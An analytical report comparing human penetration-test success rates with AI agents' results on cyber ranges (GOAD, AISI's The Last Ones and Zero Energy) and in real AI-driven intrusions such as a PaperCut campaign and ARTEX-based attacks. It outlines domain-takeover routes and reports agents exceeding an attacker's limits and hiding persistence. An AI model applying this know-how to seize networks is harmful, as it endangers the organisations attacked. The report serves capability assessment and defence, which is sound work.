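CISA (2022), an analysis of 112 assessments from fiscal year 2021, clearly attributes 51% of "successful attempts to gain initial access" to valid accounts, but its wording for phishing links is ambiguous. The statement that they "were successful 36 percent of the time" probably means that phishing links made up 36% of the successes, though it could be read as saying that 36% of phishing attempts worked.

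The same CISA analysis includes a sample attack path with 11 stages, from getting in to stealing data. Its similarity to Positive Technologies' 2023 average of about 11 steps is a coincidence. CISA's stages are categories from a standard list of attackers' methods, and its sample path continues well past the point where an attacker becomes domain administrator.

CISA's *Cyber Assessments* also gives a sample path and percentages by technique for 2023. CISA could presumably calculate a rate of domain control from its client reports, which would be valuable because the agency has nothing to sell. The rate would still reflect some selection, since organisations ask for these assessments. The testers also get only a week on the internal network, which is less than many commercial testers get.

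There may be less of this evidence in future. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reports that CISA is ending six of its free services because of its workload.

### Reports on single tests

CISA also publishes detailed accounts of individual tests, most of which went badly for the defenders. Its testers gained full control of the domain in at least four red-team exercises: the eight-month attack on the federal agency, the two exercises of 2026, and one at a critical infrastructure organisation, described in November 2024. In that last case, they got in through a remote-control script left behind by another firm's earlier security assessment, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*.

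In another exercise, testers targeted a large organisation that CISA (2023) credited with "a mature cyber posture". They moved between geographically separate sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* adds that their access was persistent and undetected.

The agency's report on a healthcare organisation covers an ordinary two-week test in January 2023. HIPAA Journal describes at least five attack paths, one of them through a server that still had the flaw Microsoft fixed in 2017. It concludes that an intruder who got inside could have used the internal weaknesses to take over the whole domain.

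These cases make the vendors' high success rates more believable, because testers with no product to sell found similar weaknesses and used them to take over domains, but they don't confirm any particular percentage. CISA publishes only a few of its tests, in coordination with the organisations tested, and chooses them for their lessons to other defenders. Tests in which the attackers made no progress might offer fewer lessons, so CISA may be less likely to publish them.

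Academic research on testers' work is another non-commercial source. Happe and Cito's interviewees gave accounts of quick takeovers that fit the vendors' figures, but twelve interviews about how people work can't produce a success rate.

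## How do test ranges for AI attackers compare with the networks testers meet?

Most test ranges for AI attackers are easier than a company network. They have a few machines instead of hundreds, a route that the builders know will work, and no security staff. Some are harder in one respect, because they force the attacker along a single long route, while a company network often has several shorter ones. The newest AI models can solve a hardened range with no planted route. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target domain on one such range in all 12 attempts.

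### Game of Active Directory

The security firm Orange Cyberdefense maintains a public practice network called Game of Active Directory (GOAD). *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) describes the full version as having five Windows servers in three domains. The domains belong to two forests that trust each other, so an attacker who controls one domain can look for a way into another.

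GOAD's builders planted most of the weaknesses that human testers report from client networks, including reused passwords, service accounts with guessable passwords, faulty certificate templates and ordinary accounts with too much control over other accounts. Many companies have some of these weaknesses, but GOAD has all of them on five machines, so an attacker has many routes to choose from and few machines to search.

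GOAD was still hard for AI in early 2025. Happe and Cito built a prototype that used language models to attack the range. In one run that January, it obtained an account's scrambled password and worked out the original. They presented the prototype as the first fully autonomous system of its kind to compromise accounts on GOAD, but it didn't take over whole domains.

In August 2025, Horizon3.ai announced in *Horizon3’s NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory* that its product had solved the range in 14 minutes. The firm says human experts typically need 12 to 16 hours but doesn't explain where that figure comes from.

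Antani, the firm's chief executive, said the real value of GOAD is how closely it reflects what happens in practice. His own results partly support this, since NodeZero's median time at small defence contractors, 13 minutes, is almost the same as its time on GOAD. But that median probably covers only successful tests, so GOAD seems to resemble the networks NodeZero compromises quickly, and its result on GOAD is weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

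Two of Horizon3.ai's researchers, Prinos and Brush (2026), are more cautious. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, they used an eight-machine version of GOAD to test defensive software, and they treat it as a controlled testbed, "not as a full enterprise emulation". A single NodeZero test of that lab took one to two hours. This is compatible with the 14 minutes, because their lab was larger than the standard one and ran Microsoft's security software, and a full test presumably continues after the first takeover. But it suggests that 14 minutes is a poor guide to how long a test usually lasts.

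The October 2026 result from dos Santos comes from a harness, a program that directs AI models with instructions for each type of attack and checks their reported results. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the harness started with an ordinary user's account and took over all three domains in 134 minutes without human help. The time limit was eight hours.

Much of the success was due to the harness. Each of nine models covered 96–100% of the attack techniques in the test when using it, while models without it covered only 21–54%. The harness includes seven ready-made plans for attacking Active Directory, which exploit many of the weaknesses in GOAD. The plans would help less on a network with unusual weaknesses. The paper's author argued for this kind of harness in earlier work, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

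GOAD is no longer much use for telling strong attackers apart, because nine models from six companies now score close to the maximum on it with the same harness.

### The Last Ones

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before and after their release, built a longer and harder range called "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the range requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets, or sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

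AISI credits the security firm SpecterOps with helping to design and build its ranges. SpecterOps writes in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that its scenarios are the "greatest hits" of its work for real clients and have known paths to completion.

The attacker starts on the network without credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to explore, steal credentials, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. The final goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. AISI also describes the attack as ending in "full network takeover", but a run is complete when the data is stolen. A completed run is therefore not quite the same as a penetration test that reaches domain administrator.

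The step counts aren't comparable either. Positive Technologies counts six to 11 steps in its average paths, but AISI's count includes exploration and program analysis, so The Last Ones isn't necessarily three to five times as long as those paths.

AISI gives each model a simple agent program, standard testing software and up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so a higher limit would probably have improved their results.

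Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at a later stage of its development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. (The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.)

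Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate. The two-sided 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for 6 successes and about 7% to 65% for 3, so the improvement from the first Mythos checkpoint to the second could be chance. It was probably real, though, because the newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which it solved in 3 of 10 attempts.

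Models that anyone can download were some months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 before stalling after step 11. Each run cost an estimated $46. AISI can't tell from the stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

### Which differences make a range easier?

| Feature | GOAD | The Last Ones | Client networks | Effect on the range |
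|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 5 | About 20 | Often hundreds or thousands | Easier to search, but fewer mistakes to find |
| Users | Invented | Invented | Employees with their own habits | Harder, with no real people to deceive |
| Routes | Many | One chain | Often several | GOAD easier, The Last Ones harder |
| Guaranteed solution | Yes | Yes | No | Easier |
| Dead ends | Probably few | Not stated | Common | Probably easier |
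| Age of weaknesses | Well known | Taken from real client tests | Mostly well known | Little difference |
| Defenders | No security staff | No staff or defensive software | From nobody to a team that reacts in minutes | Easier |
| Penalty for noise | None | None | Small for testers, large for criminals | Easier |
| Starting access | An ordinary account in the October 2026 test | A connection without credentials | Usually one or the other | Little difference |

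The small size of a range mostly helps the attacker. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that generates ranges automatically, and reports that AI agents needed more actions on larger networks. Across its 1,148 ranges, the agents' main difficulty came after they had gained their first foothold, which is the part of an attack that an internal penetration test examines. But a large company network can also give the attacker more mistakes to exploit. Any of 5,000 employees might have a bad password, while a range with 20 machines has only the mistakes its builders put there.

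Live networks also tend to be open. Zero Networks' *2026 Lateral Movement Exposure Report* found that an intruder could reach 80% of servers from anywhere inside the networks of the 312 companies it covered. About 43% of internal logins still used NTLM, an old Windows method that accepts a scrambled password in place of the real one. Zero Networks sells products that restrict how intruders move through a network, so it has an interest in alarming figures. If the figures are roughly right, a range that makes the attacker pass through four sections in a fixed order is harder to cross than many real networks of the same size.

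The main way in which The Last Ones is harder is that it has only one route. A model that can't analyse one unfamiliar program fails, even if it could have managed all the later steps. A human tester who gets stuck looks for another way. CISA (2024) reports that during the eight-month exercise at a US federal agency, the testers lacked the credentials to get from the Solaris servers into the Windows network, and got in only through a parallel phishing attack. The same team would have failed on a range whose only route led through the Solaris servers.

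The testers in this example also spent time on a dead end, since they couldn't have known beforehand that the Solaris servers led nowhere. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), one of AISI's range designers, pointed out that an attacker on a company network may have to link several weaknesses that turn out to be useless. He said that ranges made for training people do little to confuse the player. GOAD is used for training, so it probably has this shortcoming, although an attacker can still waste time there on a technique that doesn't apply.

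The Last Ones is known to have a solution, so when a model fails on it, the failure is due to the model. Rapid7's testers failed to take over the domain about a quarter of the time in 2018–19, but perhaps nobody could have done it from the same foothold in the time available. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts on a range could therefore be better or worse than a tester who succeeds on 76% of networks.

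Testers rely on old mistakes at real companies too, which makes the age of the weaknesses a less important difference. Another reason GOAD may be easier is that it is public. Ghanem warns that solutions to public hacking challenges end up online, where a model could have learned them in training. AISI avoids some of this risk by commissioning its own ranges.

Noise costs the attacker nothing on either range, which matters most when attempts are cheap. If a model has a 30% chance of finishing The Last Ones, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

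1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

On a range, each attempt starts from a clean copy of the network. On a live network, a failed first attempt could alert the security staff, lock accounts or crash a server, making later attempts harder or impossible. Even a client that lets human testers continue after being detected would object to a crashed server.

### A hardened range with no planted route

Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range to date, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route that would guarantee a solution.

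AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Its protections include a separate workstation for administrators' privileged work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network has three forests, for the company's offices, its management systems and its research.

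The models started with a network connection and no domain credentials. Their goal was to get the scrambled password of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. Anyone who has it controls the domain, so this goal is much closer to a penetration test's than the database in The Last Ones is.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours.

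| Range | Published | Attacker | Result | Time or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD | August 2025 | NodeZero | Solved | 14 minutes |
| GOAD | October 2026 | Harness with Claude Opus 4.8 | All three domains | 134 minutes, limit 8 hours |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Later in 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
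| The Last Ones | Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | Not given |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens, $168 |

The Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Human testers seldom need such methods, because client networks usually have simpler weaknesses. The models succeeded on a network without the usual careless mistakes, where many human testers might have run out of time, though this comparison is a guess because AISI hasn't published results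 for human experts on Zero Energy.

An error in the range's router settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach the domain controllers directly, without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models effectively started from assumed compromise. This makes the result weaker evidence about outside attackers, but it makes Zero Energy more like an internal penetration test, which starts from the same assumption. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

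AISI also had to switch off a Windows feature that protects credentials in memory, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. That made the range easier than a fully hardened network, but perhaps not easier than a typical one, since human testers often extract credentials from memory at real companies.

Other omissions probably made the range harder. It has no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten servers and old accounts that build up at a real company. Thesis9 notes that the range's small size gives attackers fewer ways in but also less to explore.

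The 12 successes also come from a single network, Zero Energy, whereas Positive Technologies' 23 successes in 2019 came from 23 different companies. By the one-sided 95% standard used for the human tests, the 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but this bound applies only to Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra might fail every time on a second hardened range if that range had no weakness the model could find.

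AISI disabled the models' safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public versions will do on request. The results also aren't an upper limit, because a larger budget, a better agent program or a human adviser could improve them.

### What defenders change

In April 2026, AISI announced that it would build ranges with active monitoring, security software on the machines and real-time response to incidents. Zero Energy has the security software, but no person or AI system responds to its alerts. The results therefore don't show whether the Astra models could have avoided detection or kept their access once someone tried to remove them.

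*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) tested AI attackers on ranges of various sizes, with and without AI agents as defenders. The attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders and 0–55% of the time with them. On one range, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker off all 15 machines. On another, the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

These figures show that a response can make a large difference, but they predate the Astra models. Stronger models could help either side, and the April results don't show which would gain more.

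Automated security software can be enough to stop a known product. In early trials by Prinos and Brush, Microsoft's software locked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal credentials. Several tests in a row produced almost nothing. But alerts from earlier tests had piled up, and the software had rated the machines as high-risk. Prinos and Brush had to clear these alerts after each test to get useful results. The software would probably react more slowly to an intruder on a network with no recent alerts.

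Adding a capable defender doesn't necessarily make a range more realistic, because real organizations differ widely in how well they defend themselves. An undefended range is a reasonable model of the government body in CISA's 2026 exercises, which never noticed its attackers, but a poor model of the water utility, which quickly shut them out.

### Twenty hours and three to five days

AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour working days. Positive Technologies' testers typically need three to five days to take over a domain. The similarity between these times doesn't by itself show that a model that finishes The Last Ones can do a tester's job.

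It's weak evidence for that, partly because AISI chose how long to make the range. Adding another ten steps would have raised the estimate without any change in company networks. The 20 hours are also an estimate, not the measured time of experts who completed the attack. AISI timed people on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and warns that its estimates for the rest could be too high or too low.

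An expert on The Last Ones also spends the time differently from a tester on a client's network. The range's 32 steps all lead towards the goal, and some require skills that internal tests rarely call for. The tester may spend most of the time searching machines that turn out to be useless, waiting for a password to be cracked or avoiding anything that could interrupt the client's business. If Positive Technologies' five days are calendar days, they are six times as long as AISI's estimate.

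Even a well-measured human time would be a poor guide to how long an AI attacker needs. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. For example, Horizon3.ai estimates that the GOAD range takes an expert 12 to 16 hours. NodeZero solved it in 14 minutes, while the harness with Claude Opus 4.8 needed 134 minutes, nearly ten times as long.

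## How quickly have AI attackers taken over domains in real networks?

AI agents have taken over real domains in as little as five minutes, but in the best-documented campaign they did so at only 12 of 395 victims (3%). The figures come from GreyNoise, a security firm that studies attackers by luring them to its own network of sensors. In August and September 2026, it followed a campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program.

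Two other reports give attack times, but not the time to domain administrator. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an intrusion that took less than 10 hours, but doesn't mention Active Directory. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, but that access seems to have been to cloud services.

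| Case | Starting point | Domain taken? | Time | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut campaign | A flaw in an internet-facing print server | At 12 of 395 organisations | 5 to 144 minutes where it succeeded | Gave instructions, set limits and interrupted the work |
| Unit 42's ransomware case | A public interface for other programs | Not reported | Under 10 hours for the whole attack | Set goals and made the important decisions |
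| Cloud attacks behind the FBI's figure | The internet | Not in the timed cases | Under 3 hours to privileged cloud access | Set goals and left much of the work to agents |

### From an empty workspace to 440 servers

PaperCut published a security warning on 27 August. Four days later, at 14:45 UTC, an attacker who probably speaks Russian created an empty workspace and downloaded the patched and unpatched versions of the software, which can be compared to find the flaws. With the help of AI, the attacker developed a working exploit and tested it in a private lab with an Active Directory server and eight made-up users.

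The attacker broke into the first real victim, in Australia, just under four hours after starting. By 21:00, two hours and 20 minutes later, the attacker had domain administrator rights there. The whole process took about six and a quarter hours, including developing the attack, which human testers rarely have to do.

The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a model write and run code, but used a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. By the end of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

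| How far the attacker got | All servers | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 | 204 |
| Collected credentials | 280 (64%) | 129 (63%) |
| Collected system or domain secrets | 147 (33%) | 67 (33%) |
| Gained domain administrator rights | 12 (2.7%) | 7 (3.4%) |

*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) gives the 280 and 147 as numbers of victims, but GreyNoise's breakdown adds up to 440, the number of servers, so an organisation with two compromised servers may be counted twice. GreyNoise says the 12 are organisations, so the rate of domain takeover is 12 out of 395.

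There may have been a thirteenth takeover. GreyNoise's timeline includes the one in Australia, but its breakdown by country shows none there. If the breakdown omits it, the rate is 3.3%.

### Why the 3% is a minimum

The attacker didn't try equally hard everywhere. GreyNoise writes that the attacker left some victims alone for days before coming back. GreyNoise's count covers only the takeovers it had seen by its last observation, and it doesn't distinguish companies whose domains the agents never attacked from those that resisted them.

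The attacker's own files show that the work was unfinished. The security firm Blackpoint Cyber found them in a folder that the attacker had left open to the internet. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the attacker still had 398 systems with Active Directory on the active list on 3 September. Of these, 367 were marked as failed or incomplete. (The 398 are targets, including some the attacker may never have broken into, so their closeness to the 395 victims is probably a coincidence.)

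The attacker may also have had no use for more domains, since someone who sells access to a network can make money without controlling its domain. Nevan Beal, an analyst at Blackpoint Cyber, said in The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) that the methods were consistent with "initial-access activity", in which criminals break into networks so that others can exploit them later. He said there wasn't enough evidence to confirm this.

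GreyNoise's timeline appears to show that, in the first hour, the agents gained domain administrator rights at eight of the first 78 victims, or about 10%. That leaves four takeovers among the other 317 victims, or about 1%. The difference suggests that effort mattered, as the attacker may have followed up on the early victims and neglected the later ones. The early victims may also have been easier to take over.

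Some victims had no domain to take over. GreyNoise says that PaperCut servers usually belong to a domain, but the attacker's lists also included Linux machines and Windows machines that had never joined one. Excluding these machines would raise the rate, but neither firm says how many of the 440 servers they made up.

At the 76% success rate of Rapid7's testers, the attacker would have taken over the domains of about 300 of the 395 organisations. But human testers concentrate on one network at a time. A tester who spent seven working days on each of the 395 would need about 11 years, while the agents broke into all of them in three days. At a 76% success rate, that tester would need about five months to take over 12 domains, as many as the agents did.

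Good defences must explain some of the other 383 outcomes. Blackpoint Cyber found notes in the attacker's files about security software that had blocked credential-collecting programs. The attacker then looked for other methods. Cloudflare's web filter kept the agents out of at least one target. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps against AI agents, but doesn't say how many victims kept control of their domains because of hardening.

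Blackpoint Cyber also describes 291 targets where the attack had failed by 1 September, but we can learn little about Active Directory from most of those failures. In 231 cases, the attacker couldn't confirm that the break-in had worked. In the other 60, the agents could run commands on the server but failed to create an administrator account. At least 17 of these servers couldn't reach the domain that the attacker expected, and seven didn't run Windows.

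### Seven minutes at a high school

At a US high school, the campaign's attacker went from first access to full domain control in seven minutes. Another takeover took five minutes, and the slowest took 144. GreyNoise doesn't give an average or a median.

Seven minutes is only a little less than the 10 minutes that Positive Technologies' testers once took in 2019, and much longer than NodeZero's record of 77 seconds. So some networks could be taken over very quickly before today's AI agents existed.

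The agents also started from a much better position than most testers. PaperCut normally runs with the highest privileges on its Windows server, so anyone who takes over the program controls the machine. So the agents could skip the early steps that the tester in the meeting-room example had to take.

From there, GreyNoise saw three ways to take over the domain. Some servers held credentials for a powerful account, which the agents used to log in to the domain controller. Some networks were still vulnerable to two Windows flaws known since 2021. In the easiest cases, PaperCut was running on the domain controller or used a domain administrator's account, so the agents only had to add an account of their own to Domain Admins.

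GreyNoise doesn't say which of these happened at the school. If PaperCut was running on the domain controller, the attacker controlled the school's most important server from the start, and we can learn almost nothing from the seven minutes about how fast AI agents can move through a network. If the agents had to find credentials and use them on another machine, seven minutes is more impressive.

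GreyNoise's times also can't all be measured from first access. It gives 144 minutes as the longest time, yet reports delays of several days between first access and domain control at some victims. It must have left out the attacker's idle periods. This is a reasonable way to measure the agents' speed, but Positive Technologies' average of five days may include nights and other interruptions, so the two may not be directly comparable.

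Like other published times, the range of 5 to 144 minutes covers only networks where the attacker succeeded. The agents may also have given up on a victim when the first few methods failed, which would have kept slow takeovers out of the figures.

Education accounts for 204 of the 440 servers and seven of the 12 takeovers, so the victims weren't typical companies. GreyNoise attributes this to who buys PaperCut rather than to the attacker's preferences. The attacker took over domains from 3.4% of the education servers and 2.1% of the others (five of 236). With so few takeovers, this difference could easily be chance, so the campaign doesn't show that schools are easier to take over than businesses.

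All the victims had also left a print server reachable from the internet, which may indicate weaker security in general. Their failure to patch is weaker evidence of poor security than usual, because the warning was only four days old when the attacker began. Companies without an exposed print server couldn't have become victims of this campaign, even if their domains were equally weak.

### How much the attacker did by hand

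Markovic writes that the agents did most of the work on their own, but Blackpoint Cyber says the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The attacker's files mention a list "requested by user" and a long scan that the user had interrupted. GreyNoise's timeline also shows that the software at one point prompted the attacker for permission to continue.

Much of the speed came from a conventional script that handled up to 200 targets at once and retried failures for up to 100 rounds. According to Blackpoint Cyber, AI was most useful between runs, when something unexpected had gone wrong. It helped sort failures by cause, repair the code and record what to try next, so the attacker could continue in a later session without explaining everything again.

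For example, attempts on several targets kept failing because those targets accepted only encrypted web connections. After the project's code was changed to detect this, the next run succeeded on eight more targets. A human programmer could have made the same change, but only after noticing the pattern among hundreds of failures.

The attacker didn't have complete control over the agents. Their instructions excluded 28 countries, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa, but 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in countries on the list. Nine of those were in South Africa, where the agents took over one organisation's domain. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents didn't follow the list. Blackpoint Cyber found that the exclusions changed during the campaign, which might explain some of these compromises.

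### Ten hours instead of two weeks

Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack that took less than 10 hours. AI agents broke into a company through a public interface meant for other programs, mapped the internal network, and searched the company's code for passwords. They then got into the system that held the company's most sensitive credentials and took administrator rights and keys to its cloud services.

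This case can't count as a domain takeover because Unit 42 doesn't mention a domain controller or a Windows domain. However, the credentials it describes gave control of servers, cloud accounts and the systems that build the company's software, so the attacker probably had more power over this company than many domain administrators have. The case shows that an attacker may not need to take over a domain.

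Unit 42 estimates that the same work would normally take people around two weeks, but doesn't explain how it made the estimate. It compares the attack to a coordinated effort by several red teams rather than one tester's internal assignment. The agents were about eight times as fast if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, or more than 30 times as fast if it means working around the clock.

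A person set the objectives and made the decisions with serious consequences, while the agents chose and carried out the individual actions. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used advanced AI models, and Unit 42 supported this claim by finding files that agents had used to pass information to one another. The agents tried to hide a way back in by changing the company's cloud configuration files, but a rule protecting those files stopped them.

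### What the FBI's three hours measure

In an advisory on ARTEX dated 13 November 2026, the FBI writes that some intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". ARTEX is a free program that directs AI agents through a penetration test. Its developer released it in July and withdrew it in October after criminals and spies had used it, but copies still circulate.

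The three-hour figure apparently comes from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a report on a group aligned with the Chinese state that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) specifies that the three hours ended when the group gained privileged access to a victim's cloud infrastructure. A company can lose control of its cloud accounts without losing control of its Windows domain, although the two are often linked.

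The three hours are measured from when the group first targeted the organisation from outside, which is earlier than the starting point of an internal test. That is fast for both breaking in and gaining privileged access, but the figure covers only the quick successes. Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, and neither account gives the number of organisations where the group succeeded within three hours.

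In October, the same group used a single theft to reach more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts. It had stolen the credentials of a backup service offered by the software company ConnectWise, and customers had already given that service access to their data. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security firm Huntress, describes what the firm saw of the attack as scripted tools steered by an operator. That is consistent with Microsoft's account of AI involvement but doesn't suggest that the agents worked alone.

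The FBI's advisory contains evidence that ARTEX has helped someone take over a domain. It lists the theft of the secret key that a domain uses to issue its login tickets. An attacker normally needs rights equivalent to a domain administrator's to copy that key. The FBI doesn't say who the victim was, how long the theft took or how often it happened. It also reports that security software on the machines blocked attempts to reach domain controllers.

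Another large ARTEX campaign has no published rate of domain takeover either. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a Chinese group. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) reports that one operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations within 11 days. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after the break-in at nine of them. That is at most 4.5% of the targets, but it isn't comparable to the PaperCut rate, because the nine are counted whether or not the attackers took the domain, and the 200 include organisations they never entered.

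In an earlier case that is often cited, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, according to Anthropic's November 2025 announcement. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises Anthropic's finding that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. This figure measures Claude's share of the work, so it doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded or how long a takeover would take.

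### An authorised trial at a university

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the owner's permission. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals.

The contest measured how many genuine weaknesses each participant found and how serious they were. ARTEMIS found nine, and 82% of its reports were valid. The university's network had no Windows domain to take over in the usual sense, because most machines ran Unix-like systems and a Linux-based service managed logins instead of Active Directory. Participants started with a student account, similar to the ordinary user account provided in many internal tests.

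In this contest, nine separate weaknesses on nine machines could earn more than a single chain of attacks that ends in control of the whole network. An internal tester who found those nine but couldn't combine them would count as a failure in the statistics on domain administrator. ARTEMIS was well suited to finding many separate weaknesses because it could investigate many machines at once. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional tester, but the AI agents also raised more false alarms than people did and had trouble with programs with graphical interfaces.

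## What do the statistics say about the difficulty facing an automated attacker?

An ordinary company network usually contains a route to full domain control that an attacker can follow with known methods. Human testers' success rates are good evidence of this, but they don't measure how often an automated attacker would find and complete the route before anyone intervened. The difficulty also depends on whether the attacker wants one particular company or will settle for the easiest of many.

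### Two views of the ranges

AISI considers its own early ranges easier than real networks. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that the ranges lack the defenders and defensive tools that real networks often have, and that a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, calls for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

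Others argue that ordinary networks are no harder to attack than practice ranges. Snehal Antani, Horizon3.ai's chief executive, says in *Horizon3.ai’s NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory* that the Game of Active Directory range closely reflects what happens "in the wild". The best argument for this view is that human testers nearly always succeed, and they use well-known methods. Happe and Cito say practitioners can apply what they learn on practice systems to real ones. They also describe much of the work as matching patterns, which language models do well.

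Horizon3.ai also cites yearly reports on real break-ins. In Verizon's, for example, about 20% of breaches began with a software flaw and 22% with stolen credentials, and NodeZero uses both. These reports show that criminals use the same methods as NodeZero, but they don't show how often the methods work because they cover only attacks that succeeded.

NodeZero's results on customers' networks are a better test of Antani's claim. The product took over domains there much less often than its quick success on GOAD might suggest. The lower rate suggests that many companies' networks stop resembling GOAD once someone has fixed the obvious weaknesses. It doesn't refute Antani's claim, because repeat tests of repaired networks could explain it.

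The two views are partly about different things. To take over a domain, an attacker needs an existing route, the ability to find and complete it, and enough time before defenders intervene. Human tests are most informative about whether a route exists. GOAD and The Last Ones guarantee a route and leave out the defenders, so they measure only the attacker's ability. An accurate score on them can therefore still overstate how well a model would do at a company with alert security staff.

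The four calculations below illustrate which assumptions change the answer. Most of their rates are invented, so the results are not estimates.

### How small failures add up

If an AI agent has a 90% chance of completing each step, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of completing n steps is 0.9ⁿ. That is 53% for the six-step average path in Positive Technologies' 2019 tests, 31% for the 11 steps of 2023, and 3% for the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

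*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes much the same model for AI agents in general. In this model, a task is a series of steps, and failure at any step ends the attempt. An agent's half-life is the number of steps at which its chance of success falls to 50%. If it has a 90% chance of success at each step, its half-life is between six and seven steps.

A second route helps a lot. If a network has two independent six-step routes, the chance that at least one works is

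1 − (1 − 0.53)² = 0.78.

A company network with several short routes could therefore be much easier for this agent than a range with a single long one, even if each step were equally hard.

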